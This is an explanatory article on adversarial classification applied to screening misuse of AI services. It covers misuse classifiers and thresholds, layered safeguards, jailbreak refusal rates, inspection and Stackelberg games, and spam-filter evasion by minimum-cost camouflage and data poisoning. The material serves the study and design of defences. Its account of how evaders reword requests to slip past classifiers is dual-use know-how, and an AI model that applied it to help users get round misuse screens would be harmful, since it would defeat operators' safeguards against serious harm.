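# Adversarial Classification and the Screening of AI Misuse

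## How misuse screening becomes a game

Adversarial classification is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose subjects can gain from being mislabeled. It began with spam filters, because senders soon change their messages when a filter deletes them. Fraud and intrusion detection have the same difficulty, and so do AI services, whose operators screen traffic for people seeking help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harms. The screener is the party that runs the classifier and bears the consequences of its mistakes. An evader is a malicious user who alters a request, its timing or an account to pass as benign. Each does best by anticipating the other, so the natural tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

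### From a score to an action

A misuse classifier is typically a small AI system that runs alongside a larger one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes classifiers that step in when a user asks for a potentially harmful cybersecurity task or when the model begins to produce harmful output. A classifier gives each item a higher score the more it looks like misuse, and the screener picks the threshold above which the service acts.

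The item may be a request, an answer or an account. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that also surveys current screening practice, reports that the classifier on Claude's output scores a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and stops the reply when the score crosses the threshold. A screener can judge an account when it has a record of the account's past activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so a request that succeeds from one account can fail from another.

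Blocking is only one possible action. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber work. Anthropic has a similar fallback. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, and the company can revoke access.

A screener can also attach several actions to one score by setting more than one threshold. SpamBayes, the spam filter that Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) took as a case study in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses two thresholds to label each message spam, legitimate or unsure. An AI service can send its unsure cases to a second classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a first classifier escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second one that used more compute. The system as a whole refused 0.05%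 of production traffic, so the second classifier evidently let through most of what it received.

### The layers around the classifier

Anthropic lists three layers besides its classifiers: safety training, offline monitoring and access controls. Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse some requests. An evader may try to get past these refusals with a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI system that defeats its safeguards. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A user may not notice whether the model or a classifier refused a request, but Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows developers how to tell from the service's response.

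Offline monitoring searches past traffic for patterns of misuse and can lead to a ban. Access controls determine who can submit requests at all. Under verified access, users face fewer restrictions once the screener has checked their identity or purpose. In OpenAI's version for cybersecurity, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for their whole team.

The protection that layers provide together depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If one layer misses 10% of malicious requests and a second misses 10% of those that reach it, only 1% get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this product rule and explains why it may not hold. Layers from the same model family fail on the same inputs, and two filters that cannot parse a given language both miss malicious requests written in it. In the worst case, the second layer catches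 nothing that the first missed, and 10% still get through. Each added layer also blocks more requests from honest users. Two independent classifiers that each block 1% of benign requests block 1.99% together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

### Two errors and one threshold

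A classifier raises a false alarm when it classifies a benign request or user as malicious, and it misses misuse when it lets a malicious one through. The number of each error depends on the threshold and on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that is malicious. The table gives illustrative counts for 10,000 requests at a base rate of 1%.

| Threshold | Malicious, blocked | Malicious, missed | Benign, blocked (false alarms) | Benign, allowed |
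|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8,910 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 200 | 9,700 |
| High | 50 | 50 | 20 | 9,880 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the top one catches 15 more malicious requests and blocks 790 more honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. Let M be the harm from a missed misuse and F the harm from a false alarm. The total harm is 5M + 990F at the low threshold and 20M + 200F at the middle one, so the low threshold is better when M exceeds about 53F. The high threshold is better than the middle one when M is below 6F. A screener who considers one missed misuse as bad as 100 false alarms should therefore choose the low threshold and accept its 990 false alarms.

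Anthropic takes roughly this approach with its most capable models. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, called the safety margin, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports such a gain in accuracy from retraining on a rewritten set of rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

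Greater accuracy can help only so much, because many requests are dual use, serving both legitimate and harmful ends. A professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. Anthropic observes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but the text of the request may contain neither. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested classifiers that read a model's internal activations, using harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. At thresholds carried over from other data, the main classifiers blocked most of the harmless requests. Alternative classifiers blocked fewer of them but missed many harmful ones, and no carried-over setting gave both good detection and fair access.

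### Evasion, poisoning and drift

The counts in the table hold only if the 100 malicious requests stay fixed, but senders can reword blocked requests and try again. Suppose half of the 80 requests blocked at the middle threshold come back reworded, and the new versions score as benign. The screener now misses 60 requests instead of the 20 in the table, even though the classifier's accuracy on its old test data has not changed.

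In *Adversarial Classification*, Domingos (2004) argued that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. When an adversary manipulates the data, a classifier's performance can fall quickly after deployment, and the only remedy in use at the time was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly. Domingos proposed treating spam filtering as a game and looking for the filter that performs best against the adversary's optimal reply.

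Tests of current models show the same dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier OpenAI models. Those earlier models score lower on the set, as OpenAI says is to be expected. A high score for the newest model is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle attackers who target it specifically. OpenAI also ran tests with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, which is closer to the problem a screener faces.

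An attacker can evade a trained classifier by changing an input so that the classifier mislabels it, or poison the classifier earlier by tampering with the data it learns from. Huang and colleagues call attacks on training causative and attacks that leave training alone exploratory. They demonstrated a causative attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. It then starts blocking legitimate mail, and the annoyed user eventually turns it off. Contaminating a small percentage of the training messages was enough. Huang and colleagues observe that spammers mostly use evasion in practice.

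Data also change for reasons unrelated to the screener. After news of a serious software flaw, honest administrators will ask an AI service about exploits far more often. A change like this is ordinary drift rather than evasion if it would have happened without a classifier. Retraining on recent data usually deals with drift. When the change is evasion, retraining gives evaders something new to adapt to, so a model of the problem has to include their reaction.

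### A two-by-two inspection game

The smallest such model has two players with two choices each. The screener can inspect a request closely, for example by sending it to a human reviewer, or let it pass. The user can misuse the service or stay honest, and will do whichever gives the higher payoff. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Inspection always exposes misuse but lowers the screener's payoff by 1, while missed misuse lowers it by 20. Successful misuse raises the user's payoff by 2, and getting caught lowers it by a detection penalty of 8. Each cell of the table lists the screener's payoff first.

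| | User misuses | User stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Screener inspects | −1, −8 | −1, 0 |
| Screener does not inspect | −20, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the screener never inspects, the user's best response is misuse. If the user misuses the AI, the screener should inspect. If the screener inspects, the user should be honest, but inspecting an honest user wastes money, so the screener should stop and the cycle repeats. No pair of fixed choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that this circular pattern of preferences produces an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

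To find the equilibrium, let p be the probability that the screener inspects and q the probability that the user misuses the service. A player will randomise only if both options have the same expected payoff. For the screener, inspecting yields −1 and not inspecting yields −20q, which are equal when q = 1/20. For the user, honesty yields 0 and misuse yields 2(1 − p) − 8p, which is zero when p = 1/5. In equilibrium, the screener inspects one request in five, one user in twenty misuses the service, and the screener loses 1 per request on average.

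Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. Doubling the detection penalty to 16 therefore leaves misuse at 5% but lowers the inspection rate to 11%, because the screener needs fewer inspections to keep the user indifferent. The opposite case, a small penalty, matters for AI services. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a forum post on OpenAI's safeguards, doubts that bans will work, since a banned user can switch to another account. If a ban amounts to a penalty of only 1, the screener has to inspect two requests in three. Halving the cost of inspection, however, lowers the misuse rate q to 2.5%.

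Real data on such games are scarce, but Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, compares a model of ticket control with figures from public transport in Munich. In the model, inspectors check a passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and a passenger dodges the fare with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. Munich's inspection rate roughly matched the first formula. The second implies that fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but according to the city treasurer they covered about half. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, a form of evasion that the two-by-two game does not include, and that the checks took too little account of differences in how people travel.

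The outcome also depends on the order of moves. In a Stackelberg game, as *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) defines it, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes the commitment before choosing a best response. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Suppose the screener credibly announces that it will inspect 21% of requests. The user's expected payoff from misuse is then 2 × 0.79 − 8 × 0.21 = −0.10, so the user stays honest. The screener loses only the 0.21 per request spent on inspections, compared with 1 before. Von Stengel obtains the same kind of gain in a game over many periods, and the handbook chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this leadership as a natural feature of inspection. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes applying to AI oversight a family of Stackelberg games in which a defender spreads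 limited resources over many targets.

This kind of commitment works only while each random draw stays secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if the attacker sees the chosen configuration before acting, randomising cannot beat the best fixed configuration. In the example, a user who could tell which requests the screener inspects would behave on those and misuse the rest. The screener would then lose about 16 per request, compared with 1 if it inspected everything.

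The inspection in the example never errs, but every classifier does. Avenhaus includes both missed violations and false alarms in a second model, on arms control. If everyone is honest, the test produces only false alarms, so the inspector would rather switch it off. Complete honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium unless the inspector commits in advance. The equilibrium rate of violation x satisfies 1/x = 1 + ((c − a)/e) × (D/A), where D is the detection rate, A is the false-alarm rate, and c, a and e are the inspector's losses from a missed violation, a caught violation and a false alarm. At the middle threshold from the earlier table, D = 0.80 and A = 0.02. With c = 20, a = 2 and e = 1, x is 1/721, or about 0.14%.

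That figure is also the base rate at which a classifier with no running cost becomes worth using, which helps explain why AI services screen in stages. Most users would never misuse the service. If only 1% would, sending every request to a reviewer at a cost of 1 loses more than it saves, since the break-even rate for inspection was 5%. The screener would do better to inspect nobody, and the whole 1% would go ahead. Running the classifier on all traffic is still worthwhile at 1%. Of the 280 requests it flags, 80 are malicious, or 29%, which is far enough above the break-even rate to justify reviewing them. The calculation holds only while evaders keep sending requests that the classifier can recognise, and this game gives users no way to disguise them.

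## The cost of disguise and the first spam-filter game

A spammer can get almost any advertisement past a filter by changing enough of it, but the altered version may no longer sell anything. Domingos, Nilesh Dalvi, Mausam, Sumit Sanghai and Deepak Verma built their 2004 spam-filter game around this trade-off. Their evader looks for the change that gets a message through with the least loss, and makes it only if getting through is worth more than that loss. Their screener does the same calculation to recognise messages that have probably been disguised.

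### What a change costs

Evasion cost is what the evader loses by changing a request, an account or its timing so that it passes as benign. The loss can be effort, money or usefulness of the result. In the model, a message x is a list of features x₁, …, xₙ, such as whether a given word occurs in it. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs the evader Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and leaving it alone costs nothing. The cost of turning x into another message x′ is the sum over all features:

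W(x, x′) = W₁(x₁, x₁′) + … + Wₙ(xₙ, xₙ′)

Changing some features hurts an evader far more than changing others. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives each feature a weight, which is zero if the evader does not care about the feature and infinite if it must stay the same. The link to the spammer's shop has a high weight because the message earns little without it.

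The cost of disguise also varies between items. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) estimated the dollar cost of the changes needed to get past a bot detector. With the limited set of changes it allowed, a successful disguise existed for 70% of the examples. The cheapest disguise for each example cost $35.70 on average and ranged from $0.02 to $281.60, and all these prices are lower bounds. When the disguise also had to make the detector highly confident in its wrong answer, one existed for only 19% of the examples.

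Attempts that cost two cents to disguise can matter more than the average cost. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) considers phishing attempts that a classifier catches but would miss after a single change of the cheapest kind. If these make up half of the caught attempts, the median evasion cost cannot exceed the price of that change. Switching to another classifier that uses the same features helps only if it leaves fewer attempts that one such change would get through. Otherwise the screener has to drop the features that are cheap to change, make them harder to manipulate or raise the price of changing them.

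### The players' utilities and the gap

Each player in the game has a utility for every combination of the filter's decision and the truth about the message. The screener's utility U_S is positive for correct decisions and negative for false alarms and missed spam. The evader's utility U_E is positive when spam passes, negative when the filter flags it (the detection penalty) and zero for legitimate mail. Let A(x) be the message that goes out in place of x, C the filter's decision and y the truth. Legitimate senders change nothing, so A(x) = x for them. The players maximise these averages over all mail:

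Screener: U_S(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features used

Evader: U_E(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

Measuring a word in an email costs practically nothing, so the spam experiments leave that part of the framework untested.

The filter is naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It learns from past mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, and it treats the words as independent within each class. Its suspicion score is the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam:

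score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

A word four times as common in spam adds log 4, or about 1.4, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. The filter blocks a message when its odds exceed a threshold T, which follows from the screener's utilities:

T = [U_S(allow, legitimate) − U_S(block, legitimate)] / [U_S(block, spam) − U_S(allow, spam)]

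The numerator is the loss from a false alarm compared with the right decision, and the denominator is the same loss for missed spam. In the experiments, a correct decision scores 1 and missed spam scores −1. If a false alarm scores −10, T is 11/2 = 5.5, and the filter blocks messages that it rates more than about 85% likely to be spam. If a false alarm scores −1,000, T is 500.5 and the threshold rises to 99.8%.

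The gap for a message x is gap(x) = score(x) − log T. If the gap is positive, the filter blocks the message unless the evader lowers its score by at least that much.

### Minimum-cost camouflage

Domingos and colleagues call the cheapest version of a message that passes its minimum-cost camouflage. To find it, let δ(i, v) be 1 if the evader changes feature i to the value v and 0 otherwise, and let Δ(i, v) be the resulting drop in the score. The evader then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers:

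Minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) δ(i, v)

subject to Σ Δ(i, v) δ(i, v) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature.

The evader uses the camouflage only if it costs less than the gain from passing, G = U_E(allow, spam) − U_E(block, spam).

Suppose a spammer can make three changes to a message. Change A lowers the score by 2 and costs 1, change B lowers it by 1 and costs 1, and change C lowers it by 3 and costs 4. Getting past the filter is worth 3.

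| Gap | Cheapest changes | Cost | Does the spammer disguise the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | A | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | A and B | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | C with A or B | 5 | No |
| 5 | A and C | 5 | No |
| 6 | A, B and C | 6 | No |

Change C alone would close a gap of 3, but A and B together close it at a cost of 2. If the gap grows by 1, the cost rises to 5, so the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. A screener who lowers log T by 1 adds 1 to every gap. This catches more undisguised spam and makes some disguises too costly, but it also causes more false alarms.

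With hundreds of words to choose from, checking every combination is hopeless. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Domingos and colleagues round the scores to whole numbers and build the answer up one feature at a time. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w using only the first i features. Then

F(i, w) = min over v of [F(i − 1, w − Δ(i, v)) + Wᵢ(xᵢ, v)],

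where leaving the feature alone is one of the options. In the example, A and B cannot close a gap of 4 by themselves, so F(2, 4) is infinite. With C available, F(3, 4) = F(2, 1) + 4 = 5. A shortcut removes hopeless cases first. The best change here buys 2 points per unit of cost, so a spammer with 3 to spend can never close a gap above 6.

The gain G is the difference between the payoffs for passing and for getting caught, so a heavier penalty for detection gives the spammer more reason to disguise a message. Suppose the 3 in the example consists of 2 for passing and a detection penalty of 1. If the screener raises the penalty to 4, G becomes 6, and the spammer now accepts a disguise cost of 5 to close a gap of 4. The spammer's payoff is then 2 − 5 = −3, which is better than the −4 for getting caught. Sending nothing would give 0, but the model does not include that choice. A heavier penalty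 in this game can therefore only lead to more disguise, not less spam. Domingos and colleagues list deterrence among the extensions still to be made, and their experiments set the penalty to zero.

### A filter that anticipates the disguise

Disguise makes only one of the filter's estimates wrong. Legitimate mail looks the same as before, and spam is still the same share of the total, but some kinds of message now occur in spam more often and others less. The corrected probability adds up every original that a spammer would turn into x′:

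P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if a spammer would send it unchanged, either because it already passes or because disguising it costs too much. The adversary-aware filter puts P′ in place of P and compares the new odds with the same threshold T. (The printed algorithm has the utility of missed spam in one place where it needs the utility of a false alarm, so anyone reimplementing it should follow the formula instead.)

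For example, a sample of undisguised mail might contain one kind of message 221 times as spam and twice as legitimate mail. Its odds are 110.5, so if T = 5.5, its log odds are 3 points above log T. Changes A and B turn it into a second kind of message, which occurs in the same sample 11 times as spam and twice as legitimate mail. The odds of the second kind are exactly 5.5, so the plain filter lets it through. Without disguise, the plain filter misses 11 spam messages and blocks 2 legitimate ones. Once spammers disguise all 221, it misses 232 and still blocks 2.

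The adversary-aware filter predicts 232 spam messages of the second kind and 2 legitimate ones, so it blocks that kind at odds of 116 to 1. It lets messages of the first kind through because spammers would have disguised any spam among them. It misses no spam and blocks 2 legitimate messages, a better result than the plain filter's before anyone used a disguise. The disguise helps the screener by separating spam from legitimate messages of the first kind.

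In practice, a screener cannot list every original that might lie behind x′, but Domingos and colleagues prove a result that narrows the search. If x′ is the lowest-cost disguise of some message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise of any version of that message in which some of the changes have already been made. The proof assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps. A screener can therefore start from x′, undo one change at a time and, once a change is ruled out, ignore every combination that includes it. Summing over only the originals that are a single change away gives a lower bound on the full sum, and in the experiments this bound was good enough for classification.

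### The Ling-Spam experiment

The main test used Ling-Spam, a public collection that Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues assembled in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. It contains 2,412 messages to a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos had received. Domingos and colleagues gave the spammer a gain of 20 for each spam message that got past the filter and tested three kinds of disguise separately: adding words at a cost of 1 each, adding text at a cost of 0.1 per character, and replacing words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each. Each cell of the table gives the number of spam messages missed, followed by the number of legitimate messages blocked.

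| Filter and disguise | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, none | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Plain, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Plain, added characters | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added characters | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Plain, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
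| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

With a false-alarm penalty of 10, adding words gets all 481 spam messages past the plain filter, but a filter that anticipates the additions misses only 93. Synonyms limit the spammer more, getting 408 messages past the plain filter. Anticipating them also helps less, and the adversary-aware filter still misses 164. The synonym test used a different statistical model of text, which may explain part of the difference.

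The penalty for a false alarm depends on what the filter does with blocked mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues considered one false alarm as bad as 999 missed spam messages if the filter deletes what it blocks. They lowered the ratio to 9 if the filter returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address. They concluded that a naive Bayes filter was not safe enough to use at the 999 ratio.

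At such high penalties, one message can determine which filter scores higher. Based on the counts in the table, at a penalty of 1,000 the plain filter has an average utility of about 0.54 on undisguised mail, while the adversary-aware filter has 0.89 under attack. Almost all of the difference comes from one legitimate message that the plain filter blocks. The mail was also easier to sort than an ordinary inbox, because messages to a linguistics list share a subject that spam rarely mentions. The recovery of missed spam is much stronger evidence because it involves hundreds of messages.

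The pattern also appears in a second collection, of 789 spam and 642 legitimate messages. Disguise pushed the plain filter's average utility below zero, while the adversary-aware filter again caught a large share of the spam. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, used a third collection, Spambase, of 4,601 emails. Their adversary-aware filter did better on disguised mail than a plain filter did on undisguised mail. The spammers in that test could add only one word, but in a related experiment by Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, adding one word raised the share of spam that a plain filter missed from 19% to 50%.

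All these results depend on which side moves last. The 481 misses occurred when the spammer adapted to a fixed filter, and the 93 when the filter adapted to a fixed disguise. Neither figure is a prediction of what happens when both sides keep adapting.

### Why the repeated game never settles

Domingos and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with spammers adding words to the Ling-Spam messages. In each round, the spammer fit a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and chose the best disguise against that model, and the screener then adapted to it. The adversary-aware filter beat the plain one in every round, but its utility alternated between two values, and the players never reached an equilibrium.

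This happens because the added words become better or worse evidence of legitimate mail as spammers change which ones they use. Spammers might start by adding one group of words that are common in legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter no longer treats those words as signs of legitimate mail, because so much spam now contains them, and the spammers switch to a second group. The first group then disappears from spam, so its words lower the suspicion score again after the next retraining, and the spammers return to them.

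*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar cycle can occur in a simpler game. The classifier adds up weighted features, and the adversary can shift every feature by a fixed amount. Suppose a feature averages +1 in malicious items and −1 in benign ones, and the adversary can shift it by 2. If the classifier treats high values as malicious, the adversary moves the malicious average down to −1 and the benign average up to +1. The retrained classifier then treats low values as malicious. The adversary starts again from the original data and shifts the feature the other way, so retraining flips the sign of the weight again. When there are many such features, training may never converge.

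The game of Balcan and colleagues nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium without any randomness, in which the classifier gives no weight to features that the adversary can push across the boundary. For a spam filter, this would mean ignoring words that anyone can easily add. Ignoring such features can reduce accuracy on data that nobody has manipulated, where many weak features can together make a classifier very accurate.

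That equilibrium depends on an adversary who changes items even when the change achieves nothing. The spammer of Domingos and colleagues is penalised for changes and leaves hopeless messages alone. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who is also penalised for changes, and proves that no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium in that case. Its attacker can alter benign items too, so the proof does not apply directly to spam, but it makes the alternation less surprising. Equilibria may exist if the players randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate ones exist under randomisation, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) computes exact ones for a game with discrete choices.

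A screener can also try to stop the cycle by keeping old disguises in its training data. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes a method that adds each new disguised item to the training data until there are none left to add. Its performance guarantee requires that the screener never remove or reweight the items added earlier. A spam filter trained this way would still treat the first group of words as suspicious after spammers had moved on to the second, so it would be more likely to block legitimate mail that uses those words.

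### The equilibrium theorem and its limits

Domingos and colleagues state a theorem for the special case where changing one message into another either costs the evader exactly 1 or is impossible. In that case there is at least one Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of possible messages. The paper omits the proof.

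Even this case has little practical use, because the number of possible messages is enormous. Three words that can each be present or absent give 8 possible messages and 2⁸ = 256 possible filters, since a filter can allow or block each message. Ten words give 1,024 messages, and the number of possible filters has 309 digits. The best general methods for finding equilibria can take time exponential in the number of strategies, which adds a third layer of exponential growth. The players would also need to know the exact probability of every message.

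Domingos and colleagues also object that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally, which real spammers often do not. Faster computers would not remove this problem, and standard game theory gives no guidance for playing against a suboptimal opponent. The researchers therefore let the players take turns, each responding to the other's last move, which they consider closer to what happens in practice. Ríos Insua and colleagues call this approach "forward myopic" because neither player plans for the other's reply.

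### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that each player knows the other's costs and utilities, and that the spammer knows the filter's probabilities. Domingos and colleagues admit this is unlikely but think each side can make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption unrealistic and study evaders who must first learn about the classifier. Ríos Insua and colleagues think hardly anyone except an insider has such knowledge, although an evader who moves second has time to observe the filter and learn.

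Operators of AI services reveal part of what an evader would want to know. According to *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI describe their classifier systems openly, and the most widely used guard models (ready-made classifiers for screening AI traffic) are available on public sites. An evader can therefore know how a screen works in general without knowing its scores or threshold. It is harder to justify assuming that the screener knows enough about the evader, because the adversary-aware filter requires knowing how much the evader loses by making each change and gains by passing.

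The model also assumes that the spammer believes the filter is naive. In the earlier example with 221 spam messages, the adversary-aware filter lets the original kind of message through because it is designed on the assumption that spammers will disguise it. A spammer who realises this can send all 221 messages unchanged, and every one will pass.

Naveiro and colleagues deal with this by treating the spammer's behaviour as uncertain. Their filter draws many possible sets of costs, utilities and beliefs for the spammer, solves the spammer's problem for each and counts how often each disguise is the best choice. If the screener in the example expects 10% of the 221 spammers to leave their messages unchanged, the original kind has about 22 spam messages for every 2 legitimate ones, or odds of 11. The filter therefore blocks it along with the disguised kind, and would do so for any share above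 about 5%. Blocking both kinds raises the number of false alarms from 2 to 4.

Naveiro and colleagues compared this filter with a game-theoretic one that takes the spammer's beliefs as known. When spammers behaved as expected, the two did about equally well, as long as the first filter did not assume too much uncertainty. When the spammers' beliefs about getting caught differed from the assumed values, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy, while the first filter stayed above 87% in every test. The comparison varied only those beliefs and let spammers add only one word, so it gives little evidence of how either filter would handle a new kind of disguise.

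The remaining assumption is that nobody has tampered with the filter's original training mail. Poisoning attacks like the one on SpamBayes break this assumption. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, shows that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough for such an attack, and that an attacker could also stop a victim from receiving particular messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added ordinary English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

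Adding common words is also the disguise that worked best on Ling-Spam, so a spammer can use the same message to evade the current filter and contaminate the next one's training data. The training mail is assumed to be clean only at the start of the game. In the repeated version, each new round's naive Bayes model learns from the previous round's disguised mail, labeled by the filter's own decisions, so every spam message that got through enters the training data as legitimate.

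## Committing to a rule first, and what it costs honest users

In the repeated spam-filter game, each player responded only to the other's last move. A screener can instead predict how evaders would react to each possible rule and commit to the one that works best after they react. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the screener as leader. The chosen rule is often stricter than the screener would want if nobody used disguises, and the extra strictness mainly burdens honest users.

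### The shifted threshold

Suppose every request has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the screener blocks all scores at or above a threshold t. Lowering a score costs an evader c per unit, and getting through is worth g more than getting blocked. A request with a score of s has to come down by just over s − t, so a disguise is worthwhile when

c(s − t) < g, which means s < t + g/c.

The ratio g/c is the evader's reach. Evaders who are less than g/c above the threshold disguise their requests and pass, while those further up do not bother. To stop everyone whose undisguised score is 0.7 or higher, the screener has to make t + g/c equal to 0.7:

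t = 0.7 − g/c

If g is 1 and c is 5, the reach is 0.2 and the threshold has to be 0.5.

The earlier example of 10,000 requests gives a rough idea of how much committing to a rule first burdens honest users. Suppose that its low, middle and high thresholds were scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and that honest users never disguise anything.

| Undisguised score | Malicious | Honest | Threshold at 0.7 | Threshold at 0.5 |
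|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 8,910 | All pass | All pass |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15 | 790 | All pass | Only evaders pass |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 180 | Only evaders pass | None pass |
| 0.9 and above | 50 | 20 | None pass | None pass |

At a threshold of 0.7, the screener stops 50 malicious requests and blocks 200 honest ones. At 0.5, it stops 80 and blocks 990. The 15 evaders who score between 0.5 and 0.7 lower their scores and get through, so the only people blocked in that band are the 790 honest users. The 30 additional evaders caught at 0.5 all score between 0.7 and 0.9.

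Let M and F again be the harms from a miss and a false alarm. The lower threshold is better when 30M exceeds 790F, which means M is above about 26F. Without disguises, lowering the threshold was worthwhile only when M was above 53F. A screener who considers one miss as bad as 40 false alarms would therefore choose 0.7 if nobody used disguises and 0.5 if evaders did.

The threshold falls further as g grows. If g doubles, the reach is 0.4 and the screener must block from 0.3 up. At g = 3.5 the threshold reaches 0 and the screener blocks everyone. A heavier detection penalty also raises g, as in the spam game, where evaders always send something.

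Sometimes no threshold can separate the two groups. Let b be the highest honest score and m the lowest malicious one. If nobody uses disguises, any threshold between b and m works. With disguises, t has to be above b but no higher than m − g/c, which is possible only if

m − b > g/c.

If honest users score at most 0.45 and evaders score at least 0.7 before disguise, a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly when the reach is 0.2. If the reach is 0.3, the screener has to accept some misses or some false alarms, even though the undisguised scores have not changed.

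### Moving first and moving at the same time

The threshold of 0.5 works only if the screener sticks to it. Once evaders have adapted, every request left between 0.5 and 0.7 is honest. A screener who took the evaders' behaviour as given would raise the threshold back to 0.7 and avoid 790 false alarms without any more misses. The 30 evaders between 0.7 and 0.9 would then start using disguises, and misses would rise from 20 to 50.

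If both sides choose at the same time, neither can influence the other by committing, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. The example has no equilibrium with a fixed threshold. Evaders who score just above any threshold disguise their requests, which leaves only honest requests there, so the screener gains by raising the threshold. Once it is so high that everything passes, evaders stop using disguises, and the screener gains by blocking the highest scores again. An equilibrium would require the players to randomise.

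Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer studied simultaneous play in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) and a 2012 sequel with Christian Kanzow, looking for conditions under which there is exactly one Nash equilibrium. In their *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), the screener commits first.

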